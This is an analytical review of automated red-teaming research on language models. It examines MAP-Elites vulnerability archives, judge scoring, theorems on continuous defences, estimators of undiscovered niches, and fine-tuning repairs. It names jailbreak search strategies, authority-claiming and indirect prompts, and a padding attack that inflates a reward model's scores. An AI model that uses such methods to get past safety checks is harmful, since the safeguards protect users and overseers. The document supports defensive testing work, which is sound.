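Holmes later disputed part of this analysis in a paper with Chen, Gopinath and others, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). They argue that the number of tests is not a distorting factor that researchers should hold constant. Coverage and size normally grow together, so in their view comparing random test sets of one fixed size is unrealistic. They also cite another 2014 study, which found a strong correlation between coverage and bug detection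 across 250 projects.

In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) examined more than 100,000 tests written by 11 language models. Coverage helped to compare the models when the code was correct and the tests had to catch later mistakes, but it was unreliable when the code might already contain the bug. Red-teaming is closer to the second case, because the tester is looking for weaknesses that already exist.

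In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), nearly all the tests reached almost full coverage, and coverage had a correlation of only 0.11 with the detection of artificial bugs. A measure that is close to 100% for nearly all tests can't separate good ones from bad ones. Similarly, coverage can't distinguish between search methods that all fill a 10 by 10 archive. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) also describes earlier research that found no significant correlation between a project's code coverage and the number of bugs found after release.

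The dispute over size also applies to red-teaming, because a search with more queries will usually fill more cells and find more attacks. Two coverage figures are therefore hard to compare unless both searches had the same query budget. Archive coverage is also weaker evidence than code coverage in one respect, because the cells represent only the kinds of attack that the archive's designer thought of, while a program's lines are a complete list of what there is to run.

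Testers could also plant artificial bugs by training a copy of a model to misbehave on several kinds of prompt. They could then run the search on the copy and count how many of the planted weaknesses appear in the archive. This would estimate how much the search misses, which coverage can't do, although planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones.

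## What a count of vulnerability niches shows

Munshi and colleagues found 370 vulnerability niches in one model, 146 in another and none in a third. These counts depend on the models' weaknesses, but also on factors such as the size of the cells, chance differences between runs and how the judges' verdicts are converted into a score.

### A map of indirectness and authority

Munshi and colleagues posted *Manifold of Failure* in February 2026 and have since revised it. One axis of their grid measures how indirectly a prompt makes its request, from a plain question to a metaphor or an invented scenario. The other measures how much authority the sender claims, from none to that of an administrator. GPT-5-mini scores every prompt from 0 to 1 on each axis. Each axis is divided into 25 steps, so the grid has 625 cells.

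Each search started from 100 seed prompts and ran for 15,000 iterations. Half of the mutations moved a prompt along one of the axes. The rest reworded it, swapped names in it, added an adversarial string or blended it with another prompt. The two judges, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored ten kinds of harm, but the kind of harm is not an axis, so a prompt about fraud and a prompt about violence compete for the same cell.

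| Target | Filled cells | Niches above 0.5 | Mean score | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 (63%) | 370 | 0.93 | 366.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 (36%) | 146 | 0.73 | 165.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 452 (72%) | 0 | 0.47 | 213.2 |

Munshi and colleagues gave other methods the same 15,000 queries and sorted their prompts into the same grid afterwards. The cell counts below follow from the published percentages:

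| Method | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 33 cells, 30 niches | 5 cells, 3 niches | 31 cells, 0 niches |
| GCG | 45 cells, 173 niches | 217 cells, 0 niches | no result |
| TAP | 261 cells, 255 niches | 160 cells, 68 niches | 188 cells, 0 niches |
| PAIR | 384 cells, 291 niches | 395 cells, 73 niches | 366 cells, 0 niches |
| MAP-Elites | 394 cells, 370 niches | 227 cells, 146 niches | 452 cells, 0 niches |

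On Llama-3-8B, MAP-Elites filled only 10 more cells than PAIR but found 79 more niches. This result and MAP-Elites' lead in niches on GPT-OSS-20B are what one would expect from a search that keeps improving every cell it has reached, but the tables don't show how much these counts vary between runs.

### Figures that do not fit together

The figures for GCG on Llama-3-8B are inconsistent, because a niche is a filled cell and GCG can't have 173 niches in 45 filled cells. The 173 may count successful prompts instead of cells, or the coverage figure may be wrong. Either way, this result can't be used for comparison.

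The text also states that GPT-5-mini had the lowest QD-score, but its 213.2 is higher than GPT-OSS-20B's 165.8. The abstract gives the highest coverage as 63%, although the search covered 72% of the grid on GPT-5-mini. In a later comparison of five other models, 193 cells failed on at least one model and 296 reportedly failed on none, which leaves 136 of the 625 cells unexplained.

Munshi and colleagues also report an odd result from replacing their two judges with an ordinary toxicity classifier, which often misses harm in neutral or technical language. The number of niches falls from 370 to 288 on Llama-3-8B and from 146 to 103 on GPT-OSS-20B, and the mean score falls to 0.78 times its original value on all three models. Three separate searches would be unlikely to agree so closely, and Munshi and colleagues defend the figures mostly by reasoning about what such classifiers miss. The figures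 may therefore be estimates, although the paper's settings list three runs for each version.

For each model in the main MAP-Elites results, the number of filled cells times the mean score matches the published QD-score to within rounding. The errors elsewhere are a reason to check the released data before relying on a detail, but they don't undermine the counts of 370, 146 and 0.

### Where the ceiling of 0.50 may come from

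No response from GPT-5-mini scored above 0.50, and Munshi and colleagues interpret this as a hard limit on how badly the model behaves. The way they combine the judges' verdicts suggests another explanation. Each judge gives a yes-or-no verdict and a confidence score for every kind of harm. The settings list a weight of α = 0.5 for "vote vs. probability mean". If this is an ordinary weighted average, then

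score = α · (share of judges voting "unsafe") + (1 − α) · (average probability)

With α = 0.5, a response that both judges call safe can't score above 0.50, whatever the second term is, so the ceiling would come from the formula.

GCG's result on GPT-OSS-20B supports this inference, because its highest score was also exactly 0.5 even though other attacks on the same model reached 1.00. GPT-5-mini's mean score of 0.47 makes sense if the second term is a judge's confidence in its own verdict, since a confident "safe" would then score about 0.47. If the term is instead the probability of harm, the judges would have to call responses safe while giving them about a 94% probability of being harmful, which makes little sense.

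Other results count against that explanation. Confident "safe" verdicts should also have raised the scores of random prompts on GPT-5-mini, which averaged only 0.29, and of some GPT-OSS-20B cells, which were close to zero. The judges' separate votes and confidence scores would settle the question.

Zero niches means much the same under either reading, since the judges evidently never agreed that a response from GPT-5-mini was clearly harmful. The description of its behaviour as uniformly moderate may be wrong, because a harmless refusal could score 0.47. Munshi and colleagues also limited responses to 500 tokens. If GPT-5-mini's hidden reasoning counted towards that limit, some responses may have ended before the model answered, and the judges would have seen nothing harmful.

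The threshold matters especially for GPT-5-mini because it equals the model's maximum score, 0.50. Since the mean is 0.472, at least 72% of the model's 452 elites must score above 0.40; otherwise the mean would be lower. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 would therefore raise the number of niches from zero to at least 325, close to Llama-3-8B's 370. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same group, reports a small new search on GPT-5-mini with a threshold of 0.30. Seven of the 14 cells it filled counted as unsafe.

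### Cells that refusals may leave empty

The settings also list an "empty-cell quality threshold" of 0.05, which probably means that a prompt must score at least 0.05 to enter an empty cell. If so, the archive omits any kind of prompt that the model flatly refuses, whereas default MAP-Elites would store it with a low score.

The random prompts offer some evidence for this. Munshi and colleagues define a prompt's position by its own text, so similar random prompts should fill about as many cells on every target. They filled 33 on Llama-3-8B and 31 on GPT-5-mini, but only five on GPT-OSS-20B. Leaving refusals out of the grid would explain the gap. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a diagram in the paper shows the judge determining the position after seeing the response, in which case the position might vary with the target.

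GPT-OSS-20B's low coverage could also mean that MAP-Elites reached many of the cells it left empty but drew only refusals there. Munshi and colleagues suggest instead that the mutations had trouble reaching large parts of the grid. But PAIR filled 395 cells on the same model, so at least 168 of the cells that MAP-Elites left empty can hold a prompt.

This makes the published failure rate hard to interpret. Of the cells that MAP-Elites filled on GPT-OSS-20B, 64% are vulnerability niches. If the search tried all 625 cells and discarded the refusals, the failure rate among the cells it tried is 23%. The true rate is between these two figures, and a log of rejected candidates would show what it is.

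### A finer grid has more niches

Suppose a model fails in one continuous region covering a quarter of the square formed by the two axes. That region fills about 25 cells on a grid with 10 steps per side, about 156 on the grid with 25 steps, and about 625 on a grid with 50. The count rises even though the model is the same and the share of the grid that fails stays at 25%.

The finer grid also needs more queries. With 2,500 cells, 15,000 queries give each cell an average of six instead of 24, so the search may miss weaknesses it would have found on the coarser grid. Coarse cells can overstate how much of the space is vulnerable, because one successful prompt marks a large area as failing.

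A tester with the whole search log can re-sort the same prompts into grids of different sizes. If the count grows in proportion to the number of cells, the failures probably form a wide region. If there are four failures far apart, the count stays at about four on every grid. This works only if even the smallest cells contain enough prompts.

The precision of the scores on each axis also limits the count. Munshi and colleagues list the twelve cells that failed most severely across five models, and their 24 coordinates take only seven different values: 8, 10, 13, 15, 18, 20 and 21. Scores in steps of 0.05 would produce such values. For example, 0.40 and 0.60 fall into bins 10 and 15. If a language model scores prompts in round numbers, some rows of the grid would stay nearly empty, however many prompts the search wrote.

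If GPT-5-mini used only steps of 0.05, four of the 25 rows would stay empty and at most 441 cells could fill. One search filled 452, so GPT-5-mini must sometimes use other values, but a strong preference for multiples of 0.05 could still leave visible gaps. Three of the four rows lie at about 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on the authority axis, close to narrow bands of low scores in Llama-3-8B's map (near 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80). Munshi and colleagues interpret such bands as thresholds at which models recognise authority, but the bands may instead come from how the scorer rounds.

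### Repeated runs

The later comparison used 3,000 queries per search and three runs for each of five models. The table gives the averages with their standard deviations:

| Target | Coverage | Niches |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 27.9% ± 12.8 | 146 ± 77.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.3% ± 15.0 | 128 ± 84.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.5% ± 0.7 | 95 ± 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.2% ± 0.9 | 85 ± 1.2 |
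| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.6% ± 7.7 | 71 ± 36.6 |

On average, Llama 4 Maverick has 43 more niches than Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the 95% confidence interval for Maverick's average, calculated from three runs, extends about 209 niches in either direction and includes the average of every other model in the table. If the standard deviation of 84 is typical, a tester would need about 30 runs on Maverick to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 43.

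Coverage varied with the niche counts, so some of Maverick's searches probably explored much more of the grid than others. It is unclear why two of the Claude models gave such steady results. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 differ by only ten niches, but that is several times the spread between runs, so this difference is better established than Maverick's much larger lead over both.

Mouret and Clune also found that independent runs of MAP-Elites produced different maps, in work that did not involve language models. They attributed most of the weak cells in their archives to one run failing to find a solution that another had found, and expected more evaluations to help.

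Software testers had the same problem with fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it crash. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) repeats an earlier recommendation to run each fuzzer 30 times, test the difference between fuzzers for statistical significance and report its size. None of the studies it reviewed had used 30 runs per experiment. Running a search 30 times on a commercial language model may cost too much, but a tester can still publish the count from each run and the cells that failed in every run.

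### What happened under three defences

Munshi and colleagues tested three defences on Llama-3-8B. A perplexity filter looks for text that a language model finds improbable, a paraphraser rewords each prompt, and a constitutional rewriter revises prompts according to written principles. They then checked how many of the original 370 niches still failed:

| Defence | Original niches that still failed |
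|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 76.5% |
| Paraphraser | 70.0% |
| Constitutional rewriter | 27.3% |

With the constitutional rewriter as a defence, the number of niches fell from 370 to about 107, or from 59% to 17% of the whole grid. The defence looks fairly effective by those measures, but it looks useless when measured by the share of filled cells that were niches, which fell only from 93.9% to 91.5%.

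The share of filled cells that were niches hardly moved because the number of filled cells also fell, from 394 to about 117. The rewriter removed about 269 of the original niches, but only about ten cells in the defended archive held a harmless elite, so at least 250 of the removed niches must have become empty rather than low-scoring.

A cell could be empty because the defence kept every response below the entry threshold of 0.05, because the rewriter changed how indirect the prompts were and so moved them to other cells, or because the second search explored less. The 91.5% would understate the rewriter's effectiveness under the first explanation, and the 27.3% would overstate it under the last.

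The share of filled cells that are niches is also a poor measure of search quality. On Llama-3-8B, random prompts filled 33 cells, and 30 of them (91%) were niches, nearly the same share as for MAP-Elites.

The persistence figures need to be compared with a second search of the undefended model, because two searches of the same model would not find exactly the same niches. The perplexity filter's 76.5% would be almost no change if the second search recovered 80% of the niches, but would mean the filter had removed a fair number if it recovered 99%. Without that comparison, only the rewriter's effect is large enough to be fairly convincing.

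### Whether failure regions must survive

Munshi and colleagues argue that continuous defences can reshape failure regions but cannot eliminate them. A defence is continuous if a small change to the prompt causes only a small change in its rewritten version. *The Defense Trilemma* contains the proof. It treats a defence as a function D that rewrites a prompt x before the target model receives it, and f(x) is the harm of the response. The proof needs four premises:

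- The prompts form a connected space, so that one can move from any prompt to any other without a jump.
- Harm changes continuously, and the space contains both safe and unsafe prompts.
- The defence is continuous.
- The defence leaves every safe prompt unchanged.

Bhatt and colleagues prove that such a defence must also leave at least one prompt unchanged whose harm is exactly at the threshold. Suppose the harm of each point on a line from 0 to 1 equals its position, and the threshold is 0.5. The defence keeps 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 where they are. Moving 0.5 would create a jump, so the defence must keep that point in place too.

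The theorem doesn't imply that a failure region survives. Consider the defence

D(x) = x if x ≤ 0.5, and 1 − x if x > 0.5

This defence meets all four premises, and no rewritten prompt has a harm score above 0.5. A vulnerability niche needs a score above 0.5, so the defence removes every niche. The theorem rules out only a defence that brings all scores strictly below the threshold.

Munshi and colleagues also cite the bound

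f(D(x)) ≥ τ − L · K · dist

where τ is the threshold, L limits how fast harm changes, K limits how far the defence can stretch distances, and dist is the distance to the safe region. The right-hand side is never above the threshold, and it falls as the distance grows. With τ = 0.5, L = K = 1 and a distance of 0.3, the bound is 0.2, so the defence could make that prompt quite safe. The formula therefore doesn't show that regions far from the safe prompts persist.

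A stronger theorem by Bhatt and colleagues does prove that some prompts stay unsafe, under an extra condition. If z is the unchanged prompt at the threshold, x stays unsafe when

f(x) > τ + ℓ · (K + 1) · dist(x, z)

Here ℓ is the fastest rate at which harm changes between any prompt and its rewritten version. The defence can move x by at most K + 1 times the distance between x and z, and each unit of movement lowers the harm by at most ℓ. With ℓ = K = 1 and a distance of 0.1, the defence can lower the harm by at most 0.2, so a prompt that scores 0.8 still scores at least 0.6 after it is rewritten.

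This condition holds only if the defence moves prompts in directions where harm falls slowly. If it moves them in the direction where harm falls fastest, ℓ equals L and no prompt satisfies the inequality, as Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem then does not imply that any failures survive.

The test used an archive of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, in which 66 of 82 filled cells were unsafe, meaning they scored above 0.5. Simulated defences moved each unsafe cell a limited number of steps towards safety. With one step, 55 cells stayed unsafe, and the number fell to 29 with three steps, 3 with five and 0 with eight. These defences were not continuous, so they don't contradict the theorem, but they show how easily a defence outside its premises can make every cell in the same map safe.

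To test a case that the theorem covers, Bhatt and colleagues built a defence that moved prompts almost parallel to the lines of equal harm. The theorem predicted that three cells would remain unsafe, and all three did. Another 65 cells also remained unsafe, which is unsurprising because the defence hardly moved prompts towards safety. All these defences operated on a table of stored scores, without sending rewritten prompts to the model.

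Real prompts don't clearly meet the premises either. Text consists of separate tokens, so there is no prompt halfway between two prompts that differ in one token. Bhatt and colleagues reply that one can always draw a continuous surface through a finite set of scores. That is true, but the unchanged point at the threshold may then lie between real prompts and not be a prompt anyone could send.

Bhatt and colleagues also prove that, for a finite set of prompts, a defence that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes all others safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. Replacing every harmful request with one harmless sentence would do this, and many developers would accept losing the differences between those requests. The theorems exclude safety training, output filters and hard blocklists. A perplexity filter that blocks every prompt beyond a cut-off is not continuous,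 so its results can't confirm the theorem about continuous defences.

The experiment is a better guide to whether the regions are invariant. Under the constitutional rewriter, 73% of the original niches no longer failed. Some still did, but that is a much weaker claim than invariance.

### One cause, many niches

Munshi and colleagues call Llama-3-8B's 370 niches distinct, but they also describe the model's entire map as "a single, massive attraction basin", meaning one connected region of failure. Both descriptions fit the archive. If the model doesn't resist a certain kind of request, changing the claimed authority by one step produces a new niche without revealing a new weakness.

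Fuzzing has the same difficulty. Many inputs can trigger one bug, and *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) warns that one fuzzer can produce more crashes than another while finding the same number of bugs or fewer. Testers therefore try to group crashes by cause. One common method compares the chains of function calls active at each crash, but this can split one bug into several or merge several into one. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for testing the software built into devices, reports that such methods often greatly overestimate the number of unique crashes and sometimes underestimate it.

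A grid cell is an even weaker guide to causes, because it describes a prompt's wording and not what went wrong inside the model. Counting cells can also overstate or understate the number of causes, because neighbouring cells may share one cause and a single cell may have held attacks with different causes. Shelar and Desell's results showed that more groups need not mean better or more varied attacks.

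In the five-model comparison, all five models failed in 28 of the same cells, far more than expected if the niches were scattered independently. The models may share weaknesses. Another possible explanation is that the searches tended to reach the same parts of the grid because they used the same kinds of mutation and the same scorer.

A count also gives equal weight to scores of 0.51 and 1.00. In this grid, it doesn't distinguish bad advice in a regulated field from working malware. Reporting the counts at several thresholds, split by kind of harm, would show these differences without further queries.

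The count also doesn't measure how often people send prompts that fall in the vulnerable cells. Suppose one model fails in a single cell that receives 5% of users' harmful requests, and another fails in 100 cells that together receive 0.1%. If every prompt in those cells succeeds, the first model fails 50 times as often in ordinary use. For an attacker who can choose the cell, the second model's 100 vulnerable cells may matter more.

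### Estimating the niches not yet found

Ecologists have long estimated how many species a survey missed. If many species turned up only once, the survey probably missed others. Red-teamers could make the same estimate by treating each niche as a species and each successful prompt as a sighting.

Suppose a tester draws prompts independently from a fixed source, and 40 of them succeed. They fall into 14 cells. Six cells have one success each, two cells have two each, and the other six cells share the remaining 30. The Good–Turing estimator, which *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) derives for counting microbes, gives the probability that the next success belongs to a new cell:

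number of cells seen once / number of successes = 6/40 = 15%

Chao1 estimates the total number of niches, including those not yet found. If S is the number found, f₁ the number seen once and f₂ the number seen twice, it is

S + f₁² / (2 · f₂) = 14 + 36/4 = 23

By this estimate, at least nine niches are missing. Other estimators give different numbers. The first-order jackknife, for example, adds slightly less than the number of cells seen once and gives about 20. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) compares twelve estimators of this type, so a tester has many to choose from and should name one before seeing the results.

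Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applied these methods to fuzzing, treating program paths as species. He used Chao1 to estimate how many paths a fuzzer could eventually find and Good–Turing to estimate the chance that the next input would find a new one. That chance could help a tester decide when to stop, because it also indicates the risk of leaving a detectable vulnerability undiscovered.

Most of these methods assume that the probability of finding each species stays roughly constant during the survey. MAP-Elites breaks this assumption because every success changes the set of parents. Once the search has found a role-play attack, it can produce variants that it would almost never have written at the start. Böhme examined the bias this kind of feedback causes in fuzzers.

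The estimate of missing niches can be too low or too high. If mutations often fall back into the parent's cell, few niches have only one success, and the estimate is too low. Rainbow Teaming tends toward the opposite error because it directs new candidates away from cells that already contain strong attacks. Many niches may then have only one success because the search stopped sampling them, which makes the estimate too high.

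For these calculations, the tester needs the log of all successful candidates. The finished archive holds only one elite per cell, so every niche appears exactly once. With those counts, Chao1 would divide by zero and Good–Turing would estimate the chance of a new niche at 100%.

A cleaner procedure would make the estimate after the search ends. The tester could freeze the archive, draw parents from it at random and generate a few thousand new prompts without adding any to the archive. Every new prompt would then come from the same probability distribution. The estimate would cover only the niches that this mutator can reach from this archive.

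Wrong labels also distort the result. In the simulations of *Richness estimation with species identity error* (2020), misidentified species biased Chao2, a related estimator, downward, and taking more samples didn't remove the bias. With prompts, an error can also raise the estimate. If a judge wrongly puts one successful prompt from a common cell into an empty one, the example has 15 niches, seven of them seen once, and Chao1 rises from 23 to about 27. False niches from errors in the harm score would also raise the estimate, since many of them would appear only once.

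Munshi and colleagues predict the scores of unexplored cells with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a cell's score from the scores around it and attaches an uncertainty to each estimate. These predictions can help decide where to search next, but they depend on neighbouring cells having similar scores. That assumption fits GPT-OSS-20B's map poorly, because safe and failing cells often lie side by side. If the entry threshold removes refusals, the Gaussian process is also fitted only to cells with some harmful response, so it may overestimate harm in the empty ones.

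### When two counts are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates, and both also apply to niche counts. The figures must estimate comparable quantities, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity. The researchers liken breaking the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, a mismatch that a larger trial wouldn't fix.

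Red-teaming searches found 85 niches in Claude Sonnet 4.6 after 3,000 queries and 146 in GPT-OSS-20B after 15,000. Because the query budgets differ, these counts don't show which model has more weaknesses. For a fair comparison, the searches need the same grid, the same scorer for positions on it and the same rule for entering a cell. They also need the same seed prompts, mutator, query budget, judges and threshold. Repeating the search several times on each model then shows how much of the difference is due to chance.

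Even when all of this is equal, the judge and the other models that run the search may err differently on each target. In Munshi and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5-mini wrote the mutations and assigned the positions, and was also one of the three main targets. In the five-model comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged two closely related models. These overlaps may not have biased the counts, but a second mutator and an unrelated judge would show whether they did.

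The comparison between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 comes closest to meeting these conditions. The search used the same grid, judges and number of queries for both models, and the three runs on each model gave nearly the same count. Under this search, Haiku 4.5 failed in about ten more cells than Sonnet 4.6 (95 compared with 85). Someone would have to read the prompts to tell whether those ten cells represent ten further weaknesses or one that spreads over ten cells.

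## Training on the archive and searching again

If an archive covers a model's weaknesses, training the model to resist the stored attacks should leave little for a new search to find. A developer can check this by searching again after the training.

### The repair of Llama 2

Samvelyan and colleagues did this with Llama 2-chat 7B, a model from 2023. They built 15 archives of 100 prompts each, used 12 for training and held back three. A larger Llama 2 model wrote a safe refusal to each of the 1,200 training prompts, and they fine-tuned the 7B model on these refusals. They then tested it on the 300 held-out prompts and ran a new search of 2,000 iterations against it.

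| Test | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts that succeed, by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| Held-out prompts that succeed, by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| Success rate of a new search's archive | 92% | 39% |
| PAIR's success on JailbreakBench | 14% | 0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| Safety score from a reward model | 0.883 | 0.897 |
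| Helpfulness score from a reward model | 0.518 | 0.513 |

By GPT-4's verdict, only one of the 300 held-out prompts still worked, yet the new search filled 39% of its archive with successful attacks.

The gap arises partly because the same mutator wrote the held-out and training prompts for the same grid, and the search kept both sets because they worked on the old model. A new search gets its feedback from the repaired model, so it can build on prompts that still work.

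The new search also makes many attempts, about 320 to 640 for each cell. Suppose every candidate had only the 0.3% chance of success that the held-out prompts had. After 165 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in a cell would be

1 − 0.997¹⁶⁵ ≈ 39%

Repeated attempts could therefore explain the whole 39%, even if the search learned nothing from the repaired model. The calculation is rough because real candidates aren't independent and the 0.3% comes from a single success. But it shows why a low failure rate on a fixed set of prompts is weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who can keep trying. The fall from 92% to 39% is a fairer measure of the repair, because both figures come from full searches.

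The 12 training archives contained 12 prompts for every cell, so the model had trained on each combination of risk and style. About 39 of those combinations still yielded a working attack.

Testing the new attacks on the original model would help explain why the repaired model is still vulnerable. Attacks that also work on the original model exploit weaknesses that the first archives missed, while those that work only on the repaired model may exploit side effects of the training. Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds of search and training to make the model more robust, but did not test this.

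The result for PAIR suggests that the repair also helped against a different kind of search. However, PAIR was already a weak attack on this model before the repair, and the paper doesn't specify whether the team ran PAIR again on the repaired model or only reused the old prompts. Reusing the old prompts would have the same weakness as the held-out test.

General ability hardly changed. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute the small drop in helpfulness to training only on adversarial prompts, and expect mixing in ordinary requests to prevent it. None of these checks directly measures over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests because they look dangerous.

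### The repair of a reward model

Shihab and Afrin's search had raised the average score given by the reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by padding wrong solutions. They repaired the model by training a small set of added weights for 60 steps, leaving the original weights unchanged.

In their most careful experiment, they divided 107 problems into 53 for repair and 54 for evaluation. A search on the repair half found 20 successful attacks. For each one, the training applied the penalty

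max(0, S(attacked) − S(original) + 0.10)

where S is the reward model's score for a solution. If the correct original scores 0.70 and the attacked version 0.75, the penalty is 0.15. It reaches zero once the attacked version scores at least 0.10 below the original. A second term kept the scores of clean solutions close to their old values, so that the model couldn't escape the penalty by lowering every score.

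The search ran on the same 54 evaluation problems before and after the repair, with equal budgets. Before the repair, it succeeded on eight problems, a rate of 0.148. After three separate repairs, it succeeded on two, three and four problems, or 0.037 to 0.074. The largest gain in score from an attack fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, which is still more than half the original gain.

After repair, the probability that the models ranked a correct solution above a corrupted one rose from 0.884 to between 0.915 and 0.935. But their scores became less accurate as estimates of whether a solution was correct, because they rose for both correct and corrupted solutions.

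Other tests gave more impressive results. In one, successful attacks fell from 44 to 1. In another, Shihab and Afrin trained on 13 attacks from one half of the problems, and a new search on the other half found only one success, with a gain of 0.0092. On a harder set of problems, successes fell from 41 to none. The paired experiment is a better guide to how much the repair achieved, because these tests didn't match the searches before and after repair problem by problem, and the first two used a simpler training objective with no term to protect clean scores.

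### What the controls can attribute

Shihab and Afrin tested whether the archive made better training data than other sources of attacks by repeating the repair with attacks from those sources. They used up to 20 attacks from each source and the same number of training steps each time.

| Source of the training data | Attacks used | Problems with a successful attack afterwards, per repair |
|---|---|---|
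| MAP-Elites archive | 20 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Random search | 13 | 2, 2 |
| Systematic pass through all cells | 13 | 2, 2 |
| Strongest attacks only | 13 | 2, 2 |
| Clean solutions only | 0 | 8, 8 |

They conclude that fine-tuning on attacks caused the improvement and that the archive's diversity did not. The first claim has reasonable support, since all four sets of attacks helped by a similar amount.

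The control with clean solutions matches the unrepaired model exactly on every reported measure, probably because the clean term only penalises departures from the model's own earlier scores. There are no departures at the start of training, so the term would not change the weights. If this is right, the control is equivalent to no training, and it can't rule out that ordinary fine-tuning, for example on naturally occurring wrong solutions, would also have helped.

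The claim about diversity has even weaker support. All 20 attacks from the archive were versions of one trick, padding with checking steps, so the experiment never compared varied attacks with similar ones. The sets also differed in size, although the smaller ones did at least as well. The controls give no reason to prefer MAP-Elites as a source of repair data for this model, but varied data might still help elsewhere.

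Shihab and Afrin had also planned to exclude one kind of edit from training and test the repaired model on it. But every successful attack in the repair half used that kind of edit, so excluding it left nothing to train on. A test with reworded attacks also told them little, because those attacks succeeded on only 3.7% of problems even before the repair.

### Equal numbers of attacks

Two studies of chat models used 1,024 training prompts for each method. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, to refuse the attacks that each method had found, then tested every copy on the other methods' attacks. They counted distinct attacks by grouping successful prompts with similar meanings.

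| Source of the training prompts | Success before repair | Distinct attacks | GFlowNet's success after repair | Stable-GFlowNet's success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 94% | 18 | 5% | 23% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66% | 33 | 64% | 83% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7% | 75 | 20% | 56% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 | 0.03% | 0.8% |

Jailbreak-R1 is an attacker that other researchers trained by reinforcement learning, and Stable-GFlowNet is Kwon and colleagues' own method. Only 1.8% of Rainbow Teaming's attacks worked against the copy trained on Rainbow Teaming's prompts, but most attacks from the two GFlowNet methods still worked. They attribute this difference to the grid's predefined topics and styles.

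The most varied set gave the best protection, but among the other sets the number of distinct attacks didn't predict protection well. GFlowNet had the fewest distinct attacks, yet its data protected better than Rainbow Teaming's or Jailbreak-R1's. One explanation is that far more of its prompts worked. Another is that the two GFlowNet methods started from the same attacker model, so their prompts may resemble each other. Using equal numbers of prompts therefore didn't isolate the effect of variety.

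In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) paused at intervals during the search to train the target to refuse the attacks found so far, then reset the attacker to its original weights. Old attacks stopped earning a reward, so the attacker had to look for new ones. At the end, they trained the target on prompts collected across all the rounds.

A target trained on ordinary GFlowNet prompts still failed on 31.28% of the prompts from Active Attacks, while a target trained on Active Attacks prompts failed on 0.07% of the GFlowNet prompts. Across four targets, models trained on Active Attacks prompts resisted an average of 99.7% of attacks, compared with 91.0% for those trained on ordinary GFlowNet prompts. After training, the Qwen model did about as well as before on six tests of general ability. The Active Attacks prompts also grew more varied with each round, levelling off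 after five.

This is good evidence for alternating search and repair, but the later attacks had to beat a partly repaired model, so they may have been harder as well as more varied. The levelling-off may mean that the target had few weaknesses left, or that the attacker had reached the limit of what it could write. Both studies tested the repaired models on collected prompts, so they share the limitation of Rainbow Teaming's held-out test.

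*CHASE* (2026) is closer to a direct comparison. It kept the training pipeline fixed and replaced a reinforcement-learning attacker's prompts with prompts from PAIR. Training reduced attack success by an average of 43.2% with the original prompts and 28.6% with PAIR's. The model trained on PAIR's prompts resisted PAIR well but did much worse against attacks unlike PAIR. Again, the two sets of prompts could differ in more than variety.

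Other researchers varied the topics and attack styles in the training data directly. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), more variety lowered attack success in some cases, but not significantly, and the amount of data mattered more. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) studied guard models, which watch other models for failures. More diverse training data reliably helped them detect some unfamiliar kinds of failure, but had little effect on detection of others or made it worse.

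Training on one family of attacks is risky, but it is unclear how much an archive's variety helps when the attacks are equally strong. A cleaner experiment would train one copy of a model on 1,200 successful prompts from all 100 cells and another on 1,200 from ten cells. The two sets would need similar harm scores and the same style of refusal. New searches against both copies would show whether the wider set left fewer weaknesses.

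### How to test a repair

Before repairing the model, a careful tester fixes the query budget and searches the original model several times to measure how much the results vary by chance. The comparison of input defences on Llama-3-8B lacked this baseline. The tester also keeps some requests and at least one whole attack style out of the training data.

The training data should include ordinary requests with helpful answers. *AutoRed* (2025), for example, mixed 2,000 adversarial prompts with 7,000 general instructions to keep the model from becoming too cautious.

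After training, the search starts again from new seeds with an empty archive and the same budget. Loading the old archive would start the search from attacks that the model has just learned to refuse. The new search should cover the reserved attack style as well as the familiar ones, to show whether the model has only memorised particular prompts, resists new versions of a known attack, or resists even an unfamiliar attack. Shihab and Afrin also recommend searching the unrepaired cells before and after training, to check whether the repair made any of them worse.

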